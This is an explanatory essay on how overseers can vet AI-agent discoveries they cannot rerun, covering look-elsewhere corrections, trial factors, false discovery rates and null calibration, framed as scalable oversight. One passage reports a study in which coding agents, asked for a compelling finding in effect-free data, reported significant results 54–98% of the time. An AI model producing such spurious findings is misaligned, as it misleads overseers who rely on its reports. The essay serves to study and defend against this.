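# Vetting AI-generated discoveries that human reviewers cannot independently reproduce

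## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

AI systems can now search more data, and try more explanations for what they find, than any person could recheck. Someone still has to decide which results to believe. We call that person or body the overseer. It might be a journal's referee, a drug regulator or the head of a laboratory.

Suppose a hospital gives ten years of patient records to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs its own code. Overnight, the agent tests a million hypotheses, each linking a drug to a later illness. It reports one result, that patients on a common blood-pressure drug develop a certain eye disease half as often as other patients. Accepted medicine does not predict this pattern, so it is an anomaly. The reviewer has a short write-up but cannot rerun the million tests or follow every step that led to the result.

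Working systems already come close to this. AutoDiscovery, a tool from the research institute Ai2, takes a dataset without a research question, proposes its own hypotheses, writes code to test them and can run hundreds of experiments overnight. In astronomy, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used a neural network to search 99.6 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for odd objects. The run took two and a half days with no human attention, while a person looking at one image per second would need more than three years without sleep.

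### Four senses of checking

People who say nobody can check such a result often mean that nobody can repeat the search. That would require going through the whole hypothesis space again, meaning everything the search could have reported, including what it tried and dropped. For the hospital, that is a million tests, plus all the agent's choices about which patients to leave out and how to define the disease.

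Rerunning the reported analysis is much easier. The reviewer takes the same data and the agent's final code, runs it, and sees whether the same number comes out. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves the word "reproducibility" for this. A rerun exposes invented figures and missing steps. It cannot expose a lucky pick, because the luck is in the data and comes out the same every time. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) makes the related point that a significant result on a single dataset does not verify a scientific claim. A rerun also depends on what the developers release. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% with the random seeds or trace logs that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.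 (A trace log is the full record of what an agent ran, saw and discarded.)

A reviewer can also test the claim on new data, which the National Academies call replicability. A second hospital can check the claim about the one drug and the one disease in its own patients. Because this test covers only one claim, it no longer matters that the agent tried a million things. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did something similar on a small scale (Fortune, 2026). His agent ran 700 experiments in two days on how to train a small language model and found 20 improvements. He then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This showed that the changes, taken together, also helped the larger model, and nobody had to redo the 700 experiments. It didn't show which of the 20 caused the speedup. A failed replication is harder to interpret because, as the National Academies point out, the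 second study may differ in some way that nobody had noticed, and that difference may be a discovery in itself.

Finally, some claims come with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly, however long it took to find. For example, the factors of a very large number may take years of computing to find, but multiplying them together to check them takes only a moment. Like most claims about the natural world, the eye-disease claim has no certificate.

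An overseer who cannot repeat a search may still have one or more of the other checks. O'Ryan and Gómez could not look through 99.6 million images, but they could look at the 5,000 that the network scored highest. After they removed duplicates, 1,339 objects remained, and 163 of those, about one in eight, turned out to be ordinary galaxies. That is a usable estimate of the false alarm rate at the top of the network's list. The network's scores could not have provided it because, as the astronomers note, they are not probabilities. The estimate does not show how many odd objects the network missed further down. Looking also cannot confirm the new gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them), which remain candidates until someone models them or observes them again. STScI's press release *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive* (2026)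 gives a figure of more than 1,300 objects "with an odd appearance", which seems to include the 163 ordinary galaxies.

### Why a search may be beyond repetition

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the search. Running a million tests twice may be feasible, but reading a million outputs is not, and an agent that invents its tests as it goes may leave no fixed list to repeat. The overseer needs to know how surprising the best result is, given how much the agent tried. If a list of the tests exists, a statistical correction for its length is enough. If not, the overseer can run the whole search on null data, meaning real, shuffled or simulated data known to contain no effect of the kind sought, and count the false alarms. To check whether the search misses real effects, someone can plant a known artificial signal in the data and see whether the search finds it, which is called signal injection.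 Both methods calibrate the search as a whole, so nobody has to read its million outputs.

In other cases the data or the instrument is the only one of its kind. A star explodes once, and nobody will build a second Large Hadron Collider to check the first. Physicists have a partial substitute because two separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, sit on the same ring, and both found the Higgs boson. Data can also be unique in practice because their owners don't share them. AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an older blog essay, cites a survey of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request; 93% did not. When no new data will come, the safeguards have to be in place before anyone sees the result. The main one is blind analysis, in which a team fixes its method while the answer is still hidden. Teams can also use signal injection or set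 aside part of the data for a later test.

A different difficulty arises when the model's method is opaque. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the procedure for training a neural network is visible, and anyone with access can inspect the resulting weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). But in general, nobody can survey those weights and extract an intelligible rule that takes the network from input to output. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) identifies restricted access to the model as another, more mundane source of opacity.

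How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that if a network only draws scientists' attention to a hypothesis, and they then justify it by other means, the justification doesn't depend on how the network works. That seems right for the eye-disease claim once a second hospital has tested it. But the argument doesn't apply when the network's output is itself the evidence. If a network is used to diagnose the disease from retinal scans, a second hospital using the same network will repeat its mistakes. The overseer then has to check the network's outputs on scans for which the correct diagnosis is already known.

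Some arguments are too long to read. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that design and run experiments for days without oversight, making thousands of decisions. Mathematics has the best remedy. A formal proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Ding and colleagues rank such checkers highest among verification methods because the result doesn't depend on any model's opinion. A person must still check that the formal statement matches the claim in words. Long data analyses have no equivalent, so the overseer can check a sample of the trace log, or skip the steps and test the conclusion on new data.

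### Chance and error

The standard measure of surprise is the p-value: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. If the eye-disease result has a p-value of 0.001, then a drug with no connection to the disease would show a gap that wide in about one comparison in a thousand. Physicists usually convert p-values to a scale of standard deviations, or sigma (σ). The one-sided conversion, which counts only departures in the direction of the effect sought, goes like this:

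| Sigma | p-value | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.023 | 1 in 44 |
| 3σ | 0.00135 | 1 in 740 |
| 4σ | 0.000032 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5σ | 0.000000287 | 1 in 3.5 million |

Particle physicists by convention ask for 5σ before they speak of a discovery.

The definition assumes one test, chosen in advance. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) explain in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that anyone who searches many places and reports the best result will probably find a small p-value even if nothing is there. Physicists correct for this by multiplying the p-value by a trial factor, which accounts for every place searched. AI agents can make a p-value misleading less visibly, by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no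 effects, and the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

A false result can come from a statistical fluctuation or a systematic artefact. A statistical fluctuation is a pattern produced by chance, like a run of heads from a fair coin, and it tends to fade as data accumulate. A systematic artefact is a false signal produced by the instrument, the data or the method. More data of the same kind will reproduce it, often with a smaller p-value each time. For example, the hospital's doctors may avoid prescribing the drug to diabetics, who are prone to eye disease. If so, ten more years of records would make the drug's spurious protection against eye disease look more certain.

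Leakage is an artefact that has done particular damage in machine learning research. It occurs when information about the answers gets into the material a model learns from, making its test scores too high. The essay from AI as Normal Technology counted about 650 affected papers in 30 fields. The researchers took up the subject after finding leakage behind a line of political science research that seemed to predict the outbreak of civil war with well over 90% accuracy.

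A p-value accounts for artefacts only as well as the analyst has estimated them. Lyons (2013) calculates in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* that if systematic uncertainty dominates a measurement and physicists estimate it at half its true size, a reported 5σ result is really 2.5σ, and the correct p-value is about 20,000 times the reported one.

### From a positive result to a probability

A p-value of 0.001 does not mean that the claim has a 99.9% chance of being true. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a standard reference for physicists, warns that a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis, and that belief in a new effect should depend also on how plausible the effect was and on how far one trusts the model behind the number. Bayes' rule brings plausibility into the calculation:

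posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the test that the claim is true, and the posterior odds are the odds after the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the agent's hypotheses is true, that its test detects a real effect with probability 0.8, and that it gives a false positive with probability 0.001. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.001 = 800. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are about 0.08 to 1, and a positive result is true only about 7% of the time. Counting gives the same answer. Among a million hypotheses 100 are true, and the test picks up 80 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 false ones. The overseer faces some 1,080 positives, of which 80 are real. (This is for a positive drawn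 at random. One that lies far beyond the threshold may deserve better odds.)

A second test with the same error rates, on new data, multiplies the odds by 800 again, raising them from 0.08 to 64, or a probability of about 98%. This multiplication is valid only if the two tests fail independently, which they do not if they share an artefact. An artefact also limits how much a tiny p-value can raise the odds. If a flaw in the records would produce a result like this for one false hypothesis in 1,000, the false-positive probability cannot fall below 0.001. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 1,000, and the claim's probability stays below about 9% however many sigma the agent reports.

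It also matters what the claim predicts. Lyons gives the example of an experiment that expects 1 event if nothing new exists and 10 if the new effect is real. It records 10, a 5.2σ departure from "nothing new", and the likelihood ratio favours the effect by more than a million to one. Now run it ten times as long, so that the expectations become 10 and 100, and suppose it records 31. This is 5.3σ, practically the same p-value, yet the likelihood ratio favours "nothing new" by about a hundred million to one, because 31 is so far short of 100. (A sensible physicist would probably suspect that neither account was right.)

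The prior is the hardest input to estimate. With a prior of 1 in 100, the agent's positive result would be true about 89% of the time; with a prior of 1 in a million, it would be true less than 0.1% of the time. To allow for such differences, Lyons suggested different thresholds for different claims, from 3σ for a process that accepted theory already predicted to more than 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Nobody has a comparable scale for hypotheses generated by an agent. An overseer can measure the other two inputs, using null data for the false-positive probability and planted signals for the detection probability. The best available guide to the prior is probably the share of the agent's earlier claims of the same sort that held up when tested on new data.

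### Scalable oversight and the available evidence

AI safety researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not do or fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the idea to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 wanted to make good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it slightly differently, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The hospital's reviewer might understand any one of the million tests but be unable to follow them all, so the earlier concern about limited attention fits that case better. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does.

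One natural solution is to have AI do the reviewing. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* objects that this creates a regress, since the AI reviewer also needs verification, and the chain ends only at human judgment. The objection is partly right, but people can measure how often an AI reviewer errs on cases with known answers without redoing the rest of its work. It remains uncertain whether those cases resemble the claims that human reviewers cannot reproduce.

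That doubt applies to all the evidence on vetting. Statistical theory gives exact guarantees under stated conditions, such as a complete list of the tests, which an agent that improvises may not meet. Blind analysis and signal injection have a long record in physics, but with human teams who wanted to catch their own mistakes, and verification methods do not always transfer even from one science to another. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, contrasts physics, which relies on mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, with medicine, which needs clinical trials. Case histories of false alarms show how competent people missed errors, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody wrote up the errors that went unnoticed. Experiments on AI agents provide error rates for the systems in question, but those rates go out of date quickly.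 Gunsilius and colleagues call agents a moving target and designed their statistical correction not to depend on any particular finding about how agents behave.

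## Correcting significance for a search over a known list

When an agent reports the best result from a million tests, the p-value needs correcting for the other 999,999. An overseer who has the complete list of tests can do most of this correction with arithmetic.

The local p-value is the p-value of the most significant test, taken alone. The global p-value is the probability that at least one test in the search would produce a p-value at least as small if there were no real effects. Physicists call the difference between them the look-elsewhere effect, and the trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

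### Independent tests

Suppose first that the tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others. If there are no real effects, each test has a probability p of matching the winner and a probability 1 − p of falling short. All N fall short with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

global p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 20 tests and p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If the hospital's eye-disease result has a local p-value of 1 in 10 million, its global p-value over a million independent tests is about 0.095, which is hardly surprising. Even a 5σ result would turn up by luck in about one in four such searches.

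A simpler formula, the Bonferroni bound, multiplies p by N, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. For the hospital, it gives a global p-value of 0.1 instead of 0.095. To keep the global p-value at most 0.05, the winning test would need a local p-value of 1 in 20 million, or about 5.3σ.

The Bonferroni bound holds whether or not the tests are independent, but it can be far too strict when they overlap. The hospital's list will include drugs that the same patients take together and illnesses that tend to occur together, so a chance pattern in one test will appear in several others. If the list were a million copies of one test, the true trial factor would be 1 and the bound would be a million times too large. An overseer who uses the bound will rarely accept a fluke but may reject many real effects.

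### Neighbouring places in a scan

Tests inevitably overlap when the search runs along a continuous scale. Physicists often look for a new particle by plotting a histogram of the masses they reconstruct from collision debris. A new particle would add a bump at its mass. If they don't know that mass in advance, they slide a template of the expected bump along the range and test for it at each point. Detector blurring gives the bump a width. Two tests at masses much closer together than this width use nearly the same collisions, so their results are strongly correlated.

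When a search scans a range, the Bonferroni bound depends on how finely someone chose to divide it. In a simulated scan by Grosso and colleagues, increasing the number of test points from 100 to 350 raised the Bonferroni factor from 100 to 350, but the true trial factor for a local result of about 3.2σ rose only from 48 to 50.

The direct way to find the true trial factor is to simulate many null datasets, scan each one, and count how often its best bump is at least as significant as the real one. For a 5σ result, this takes on the order of 10 million simulations, according to *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010), which proposes a shortcut based on earlier work by the statistician R. B. Davies.

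Picture a graph with mass along the bottom. Its height at each mass is the square of the local significance there, so a 5σ bump reaches a height of 25. On null data the line wanders up and down. To be above 25 anywhere, it must either start above 25 at the left-hand edge or rise through 25 at least once along the way. Each such rise is an upcrossing. The probability of starting above the level is the local p-value, and the probability of at least one upcrossing cannot exceed the average number of upcrossings. This gives the Davies bound:

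global p-value ≤ local p-value + average number of upcrossings

At high levels the bound is almost exact, because two upcrossings in the same dataset are so rare.

Counting upcrossings at a height of 25 would take as many simulations as before. Gross and Vitells instead count them at a height of 0.5, where almost every null dataset has several, and use Davies's formula for how quickly the number falls as the level rises. For a bump whose strength is the only other thing being fitted, the average number at height c is 𝒩 × e^(−c/2). The constant 𝒩 is roughly the number of separate regions in the range, and the low-level count fixes its value. Dividing by the local p-value, and using a standard approximation for the tail of the bell curve, gives:

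trial factor ≈ 1 + 𝒩 × √(π/2) × Z

where Z is the local significance in sigma.

In Gross and Vitells's worked example, 100 simulated null datasets had an average of 4.34 upcrossings at the low level, which makes 𝒩 about 5.58. At 5σ the trial factor is then 1 + 5.58 × 1.25 × 5, or about 36. This raises the p-value from 1 in 3.5 million locally to about 1 in 97,000 globally, which is 4.3σ. They checked the method against about a million full simulations and found excellent agreement for large bumps.

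Fewer than six regions produce a factor of 36 because the search also slides the template within each region to wherever the bump looks best. This freedom inflates strong results more than weak ones, so the factor is only about 22 at 3σ. But a 3σ result is weaker to begin with, and the correction lowers it to about 1.9σ.

The template matters as well as the range. As a rule of thumb, the trial factor is the range divided by the template's width, though Grosso and colleagues calculate that at 5σ this is too low by about a third. A template twice as wide roughly halves the factor. An overseer who has the data but doesn't know what shape of bump the searchers were looking for therefore cannot work out the correction. If the width is unknown too, the searchers must allow for every width they tried, as ATLAS did for its 2015 excess near 750 GeV, which later faded. (A GeV is the unit in which physicists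 usually give particle masses.)

The Higgs boson searches show how much the correction lowers the significance of a strong result. ATLAS reported a local significance of 5.9σ and a global significance of 5.1σ over its search range of 110 to 600 GeV. The two p-values it published imply a trial factor of about 100, although *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts the factor for the Higgs searches at 20 to 30. CMS reported a local significance of 5.0σ. Grosso and colleagues give a trial factor of about 12 for CMS over the much narrower range of 110 to 145 GeV, which lowers the significance to about 4.5σ.

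Zhang and colleagues attribute the look-elsewhere effect to searchers scanning the real data everywhere but comparing the best result with null data tested at only one place. If the null data go through the same scan, no further correction for the search is needed.

The hospital's drugs and illnesses don't lie along a line, so there are no upcrossings to count. Instead, the overseer can shuffle the illness records among the patients, which breaks any link between drugs and illnesses but keeps the overlaps among the drugs and among the illnesses. The overseer then reruns all million tests, records the smallest p-value, and repeats the shuffle and tests many times. If 3 of 100 shuffled runs produce a smaller minimum p-value than the real data, the global p-value is about 0.03. This method is less conservative than Bonferroni but needs much more computing. Establishing a global p-value of 1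 in 10,000 would take well over 10,000 runs.

### How 5σ became the custom

In the 1960s, physicists reported new particles based on bumps in histograms, and many of the bumps disappeared when someone repeated the experiment. The physicists had no practical way to calculate a trial factor for each result. In *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, Rosenfeld (1968) estimated how many bumps chance alone should produce.

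Rosenfeld's figures came partly from an annual survey of laboratories that used bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Physicists were measuring about 2 million collisions a year. Each collision produced several particles, which physicists could group in various ways to look for a parent particle, giving some 35 million combinations. A typical histogram held 2,500 of these, so the field was producing about 15,000 histograms a year. Rosenfeld guessed that each one offered at least 10 chances for a deceptive bump, which makes 150,000, and he settled on "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year". Since a 4σ fluctuation happens about once in 32,000 tries, physicists should have expected several every year, and hundreds at 3σ. Rosenfeld was reviewing claims for unusual particles, and the number published was about what chance would produce.

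The figure of 10 chances per histogram was the weakest part of the estimate. Physicists who saw a bump would try different selections of the data to enhance it, which created more chances, but they also dismissed bumps that looked wrong, which removed some. To study this, Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch drew a smooth curve through a colleague's data. His program, Game, generated 100 fake histograms from the curve and placed the real one among them at random. Lynch and the colleague then asked physicists in the corridors to pick the most surprising histogram, and they often picked a fake. Rosenfeld remarked that a 2σ or 3σ fluctuation could easily grow to "4σ" or "5σ" with just "a little enthusiasm".

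He advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ. He said experimenters, who might have spent a year and a million dollars, should publish but treat anything below about 5σ as a call to repeat the experiment. Grosso and colleagues calculate that, with 100,000 potential bumps a year, luck would produce a 5σ bump only about once in 35 years.

The 5σ custom began as a rough correction for everything a whole field was looking at, so it doesn't automatically suit a search of a different size. An agent that ran a million independent tests every night would produce a 5σ false alarm about twice a week.

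Physicists disagree about how to use the 5σ threshold now that they can calculate trial factors. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that 5σ also gave some protection against mistakes in modelling the detector, but objects to applying it without thought, such as to a result already corrected for the number of places searched. For claims of new physics, Grosso and colleagues recommend 5σ even after that correction. They argue that the margin still has to cover all the other analyses in which a fluke could have appeared, and nobody can count those. For processes that accepted theory already predicts, they would ask for only 3.5σ.

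I think the calculation matters more to an overseer of AI systems than either convention. An overseer who knows how many tests an agent ran can correct for that number and then decide how much margin to add for artefacts and unreported searches, whereas a single fixed threshold hides both the correction and the margin.

### How far "elsewhere" extends

Rosenfeld used more than one count. Several teams had reported a particle called the kappa, but attempts to confirm it kept failing. For this particle, he counted only the histograms that covered its supposed mass. There were about 400 of these a year, and he estimated that they would produce roughly one 3σ bump in that time, which was about the rate at which new claims appeared.

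Grosso and colleagues describe three scopes for "elsewhere", each containing the one before:

- **One distribution.** The correction covers every mass in a single histogram, as in the Gross–Vitells example.
- **Many analyses.** It covers a group of searches, such as all of an experiment's searches for one family of particles.
- **A whole laboratory.** It covers everything that the laboratory's experiments looked at.

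Physicists routinely correct for searching many places within one distribution, and sometimes for searching many distributions. The CDF experiment at Fermilab searched 5,036 distributions drawn from 399 types of collision. To find the global p-value, the team ran the full search on simulated null data. A similar programme at CMS corrects in two steps. The first measures how surprising the best bump in each distribution is, given everywhere it could have appeared in that distribution. The second measures how often any distribution in the null data contains a bump as surprising as the best real one. Nobody formally corrects for all the searches run at a laboratory.

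One objection is that the global p-value depends on an arbitrary choice of scope. A 3σ bump may excite the student who ran one analysis but not the head of the experiment, who sees hundreds. Even within one histogram, someone has to choose the range. The Higgs teams acknowledged this by each reporting global p-values for two different ranges.

Grosso and colleagues reply that no scope is uniquely correct, so analysts must declare which one they used and why. A global p-value is incomplete without that declaration, which lets readers make their own adjustment. For example, a reader who knows the analysis was one of 200 similar ones can multiply the global p-value by 200.

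I find this convincing, but declaring the scope doesn't help much if the analyst chose it after seeing the result, so Lyons wants teams to decide on the procedure before the analysis begins. A principle for choosing the scope also helps. Before the LHC search, an earlier collider had ruled out a Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence. Grosso and colleagues prefer to include those lower masses in the LHC's range, even though this makes the trial factor larger, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there.

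The same reasoning applies to the hospital. The scope should include every test that would have led to a report if its result had been strong enough, which means all one million tests. If the agent's owner ran it on the records of 50 hospitals and sent the overseer only the best result, the scope is 50 million tests.

Disagreements about scope also matter less for strong results than for weak ones. Widening the scope tenfold lowers a 5σ result to 4.5σ, which is still impressive, but lowers a 3σ result to 2.2σ.

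### Allowing some false findings

The corrections so far control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding across all the tests. This makes sense for the Higgs boson, where the question was whether one particle existed. It makes less sense for a list that contains many real effects, because a threshold strict enough to exclude nearly every false finding will also exclude many true ones.

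The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If an agent reports 20 findings and one is false, the false share is 5%. This approach is common in genetics, where researchers test millions of variants for links to a disease and expect to find more than one.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level α among N tests:

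1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/N, the second with 2α/N, the third with 3α/N, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

If no effects are real, about Nt of the N tests will have p-values below a threshold t by chance. If k tests actually fall below it, the fraction of those that are false positives is at most about Nt/k. The procedure uses the loosest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below α.

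Grosso and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated search through 50 classes of collision. They planted a signal in 10 classes, with expected local significances from 2.5σ to 4.5σ, and left the other 40 with background only. They used the Gross–Vitells method to correct for the scan over masses within each class, then applied each of the methods being compared across the 50 classes, with α = 0.05. They repeated the whole procedure 3,000 times.

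| Method | Real signals found, out of 10 | False leads per search | Chance of at least one false lead | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction across classes | 7.0 | about 2 | 85% | 20% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.9 | 0.26 | 22% | 4.1% |
| Bonferroni | 3.4 | about 0.04 | 4.3% | 1.1% |

(The approximate numbers of false leads follow from the thresholds: 40 × 0.05 = 2 and 40 × 0.001 = 0.04.)

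In one of the runs, Bonferroni required a p-value of 0.001 or less and accepted five classes, all with real signals. Benjamini–Hochberg accepted a sixth class, also with a real signal, because its p-value of 0.0035 was below the limit for that rank, 6 × 0.05/50 = 0.006. The seventh class had a real signal too, but its p-value of 0.0079 was slightly above its limit of 0.007.

On average, Benjamini–Hochberg found about 40% more signals than Bonferroni and produced one extra false lead in roughly every five searches. The relative gain was largest for the weakest signals. Benjamini–Hochberg found 15% of those at 2.5σ, compared with 7% for Bonferroni. But Benjamini–Hochberg still missed half the signals overall, so when an agent doesn't report an effect, that is weak evidence that the effect isn't there.

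The size of the gain depends on how many real effects there are. If there are none, every finding is false and the two error rates are the same. The guarantee holds when tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version holds for any dependence between tests, but for a million tests its significance thresholds are about 14 times stricter.

Another weakness is that each strong result loosens the limits for the results below it. An agent could make room for weaker claims by filling its list with well-known links, such as the one between insulin and diabetes. The false discovery rate for the whole list would still be below 5%, but most of the new claims might be false. The overseer should therefore remove well-known effects before applying the procedure.

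### Loose screening and strict confirmation

The argument for separating screening from confirmation is that a false lead does little harm if it only prompts another test, but a lot if it changes what doctors prescribe. Screening picks candidates worth following up, and confirmation tests each one on data not used to choose it. Grosso and colleagues suggest that a broad search should flag anything above 3σ globally, and that claiming a discovery should require 5σ globally in a separate analysis of new data that looks for a specific effect.

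In the hospital example, suppose as before that 100 of the million hypotheses are true, and that screening at p = 0.001 finds 80 of them along with about 1,000 false ones. A second hospital then has 1,080 candidates to test. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5%, it needs a p-value of 0.05/1,080 for each candidate, or about 3.9σ. Without the screening stage, the first hospital would have needed 5.3σ.

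If all the real effects are equally strong and the second hospital has as many patients as the first, this two-stage search should confirm about 40 of the 100. Testing the first hospital's data alone at the strict threshold would find only about 8.

But this comparison favors the two-stage search, which uses twice as much data. If the overseer had both hospitals' records from the start, pooling them and applying Bonferroni to all million tests would find about 60. Rosenfeld came to a similar view in 1968. A colleague had suggested that experimenters publish their data as two independent halves so that one half could confirm or refute the other, but Rosenfeld decided that splitting the data did no good.

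Whether two stages are better therefore depends on where the second dataset comes from. If it already exists and covers every hypothesis, and the list of tests is complete, pooling is better. But new data are often expensive. Nobody could run a million clinical trials, but researchers could run a few on the best candidates, with enough patients in each to give a clear answer.

Unlike confirmation, pooling also requires an accurate count of the original tests. If the agent tried 10 million hypotheses but listed only one million, the Bonferroni threshold for the pooled data would be ten times too loose. The second hospital's threshold would still be correct, because it depends only on how many candidates the hospital receives. It would also be correct if the candidates came from a flexible model that searches implicitly and leaves no list.

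## Correcting for searches that are hidden or open-ended

Some searches leave no list of tests to count. Fitting a flexible model to data can involve searching through countless patterns, and an agent can keep inventing hypotheses for as long as it runs.

### The search inside a fitted model

Suppose that instead of running a million tests, the hospital's agent trains one neural network to tell patients on the blood-pressure drug from similar patients who don't take it, using only their later medical records. It picks out the records that the network scores as most typical of the drug, counts how many come from each group, and calculates a p-value for the imbalance. This counts as a single test, but training has already fitted the network to whatever differences exist between the groups in this dataset, including accidental ones. The p-value therefore describes the most striking difference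 that training could find.

Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, demonstrated the problem with random points that contained no signal. They divided the points among 25 squares, picked the square with the largest excess, and calculated its p-value from the same points. The p-values were too small, as expected for the best of 25. Neural networks trained and tested on the same points also gave p-values that were too small. An overseer can correct for a choice among 25 squares, but a network has no predefined set of regions to count, and nobody knows what number to use instead.

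The Gross–Vitells shortcut cannot supply this correction for a neural network. Grosso and colleagues explain that a physicist's template for a bump can match only a fluctuation of the right shape, at one mass at a time, whereas a network can fit fluctuations of any shape, anywhere in the data, in one round of training. The effective number of looks depends on how fine a pattern the network can pick up, which nobody sets directly. The shortcut also relies on a formula for how quickly flukes become rarer as they get stronger. That formula generally doesn't hold for a network's output, so counting weak flukes is a poor way to estimate how often 5σ flukes occur.

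This hidden look-elsewhere effect arises only if physicists use the same data to train the network and test the result. If they train a network on simulations of one specific particle and then apply it unchanged to real collisions, the ordinary correction for the range of masses is enough.

### Recalibrating, constraining or splitting

The most direct remedy, as with the hospital's overlapping tests, is to repeat the whole search on many null datasets and count how often it produces a result at least as strong as the original. Each null run must train a network from scratch and select the most striking records in the same way, so that it includes the same hidden search. If the agent tried several network designs and kept the best, each null run must do so too. The same method can be extended to a coding agent by rerunning the entire agent on null data.

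Grosso and colleagues call this method the gold standard when the computation is feasible. It gives correct p-values, and it keeps the most power because it uses all the data both to train the network and to test the result. But calibrating a 5σ result takes about 10 million null runs, each with its own retraining, and only about three of them would match the real result by chance. If each training takes one minute, the runs would take one computer 19 years. Similar precision at 3σ needs only about 2,000 runs, or a day and a half. Many overseers could therefore use this method for screening but not for a 5σ claim.

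Researchers can also limit the model's flexibility, which is known in machine learning as regularisation, by capping the size of the network's weights, allowing only a few parts of it to be active, or stopping training early. One method in Grosso and colleagues' review uses only a handful of bell-shaped components, so it cannot respond to more regions of the data than it has components. Limiting flexibility reduces the number of flukes a model can fit, but it doesn't produce a correct p-value by itself. It also hides effects too fine for the simpler model to represent, and researchers searching for anything unusual can't know in advance how fine an effect will be.

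The third remedy is to split the data, training on one half and testing on the other. An accidental pattern in the first half would reappear in the second only by chance, so the p-value is correct however badly the network overfits. Hein and colleagues confirmed this, but also found that splitting made real signals harder to detect. An effect that would reach 5σ in the full dataset reaches only about 3.5σ in half of it, even if the network learns it perfectly.

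A compromise called k-folding is meant to recover the lost power. With five folds, the analyst divides the data into five parts, trains a network on four, tests it on the fifth, and rotates until every part has been the test set, then adds up the five counts. Each record gets its score from a network that was not trained on it, but Hein and colleagues found that the p-values were still too small. A large chance excess usually appears to some extent in every part, so networks trained on different parts pick out the same region. The combined count then comes close to what a single network would have produced without any splitting. Small flukes tend to get diluted, so the error is worst for the most significant results, which are the ones that reach an overseer.

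| Remedy | Are p-values correct if there is no effect? | Power to find real effects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything on null data | Yes, if the null data are representative | Highest | About 10 million retrainings at 5σ |
| Limit flexibility | Not by itself | Better for broad effects, worse for fine ones | The right limit depends on the unknown effect |
| Split in half | Yes | Lower | Each step has half the data |
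| k-folding | Approximately | Usually between splitting and full calibration | Least reliable for the strongest results |

Hein and colleagues consider k-folding an effective balance, and a moderate number of null runs can correct much of its bias. Grosso and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody has established that this correction works at high significance or measured how much power k-folding loses compared with full calibration. K-folding seems a reasonable way to choose candidates but a poor basis for a final claim. Limiting flexibility combines well with any of the other methods because it makes extreme flukes rarer, which leaves less for the calibration to correct.

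### When null data don't match the real data

All of this assumes that the null data resemble the real data in every respect except the effect. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, show how badly the assumption can fail. Their method turns a network's anomaly score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of n null events:

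p-value = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the new event is also a null event, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The formula then gives a valid p-value even if nobody knows how the network works. With 999 null scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Araz and Spannowsky applied this to simulated collisions from a public benchmark, the LHC Olympics. They took the null scores from collisions with masses on either side of the range where a new particle might appear. But the features the network used were correlated with mass, so ordinary collisions inside the range scored higher than those outside it. This mismatch alone produced an apparent excess of about 46σ. Reweighting the null scores to correct for the mismatch removed the excess. In a wider scan, standard methods found excesses of about 5σ even where there was no signal,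 while the corrected method produced no false alarms.

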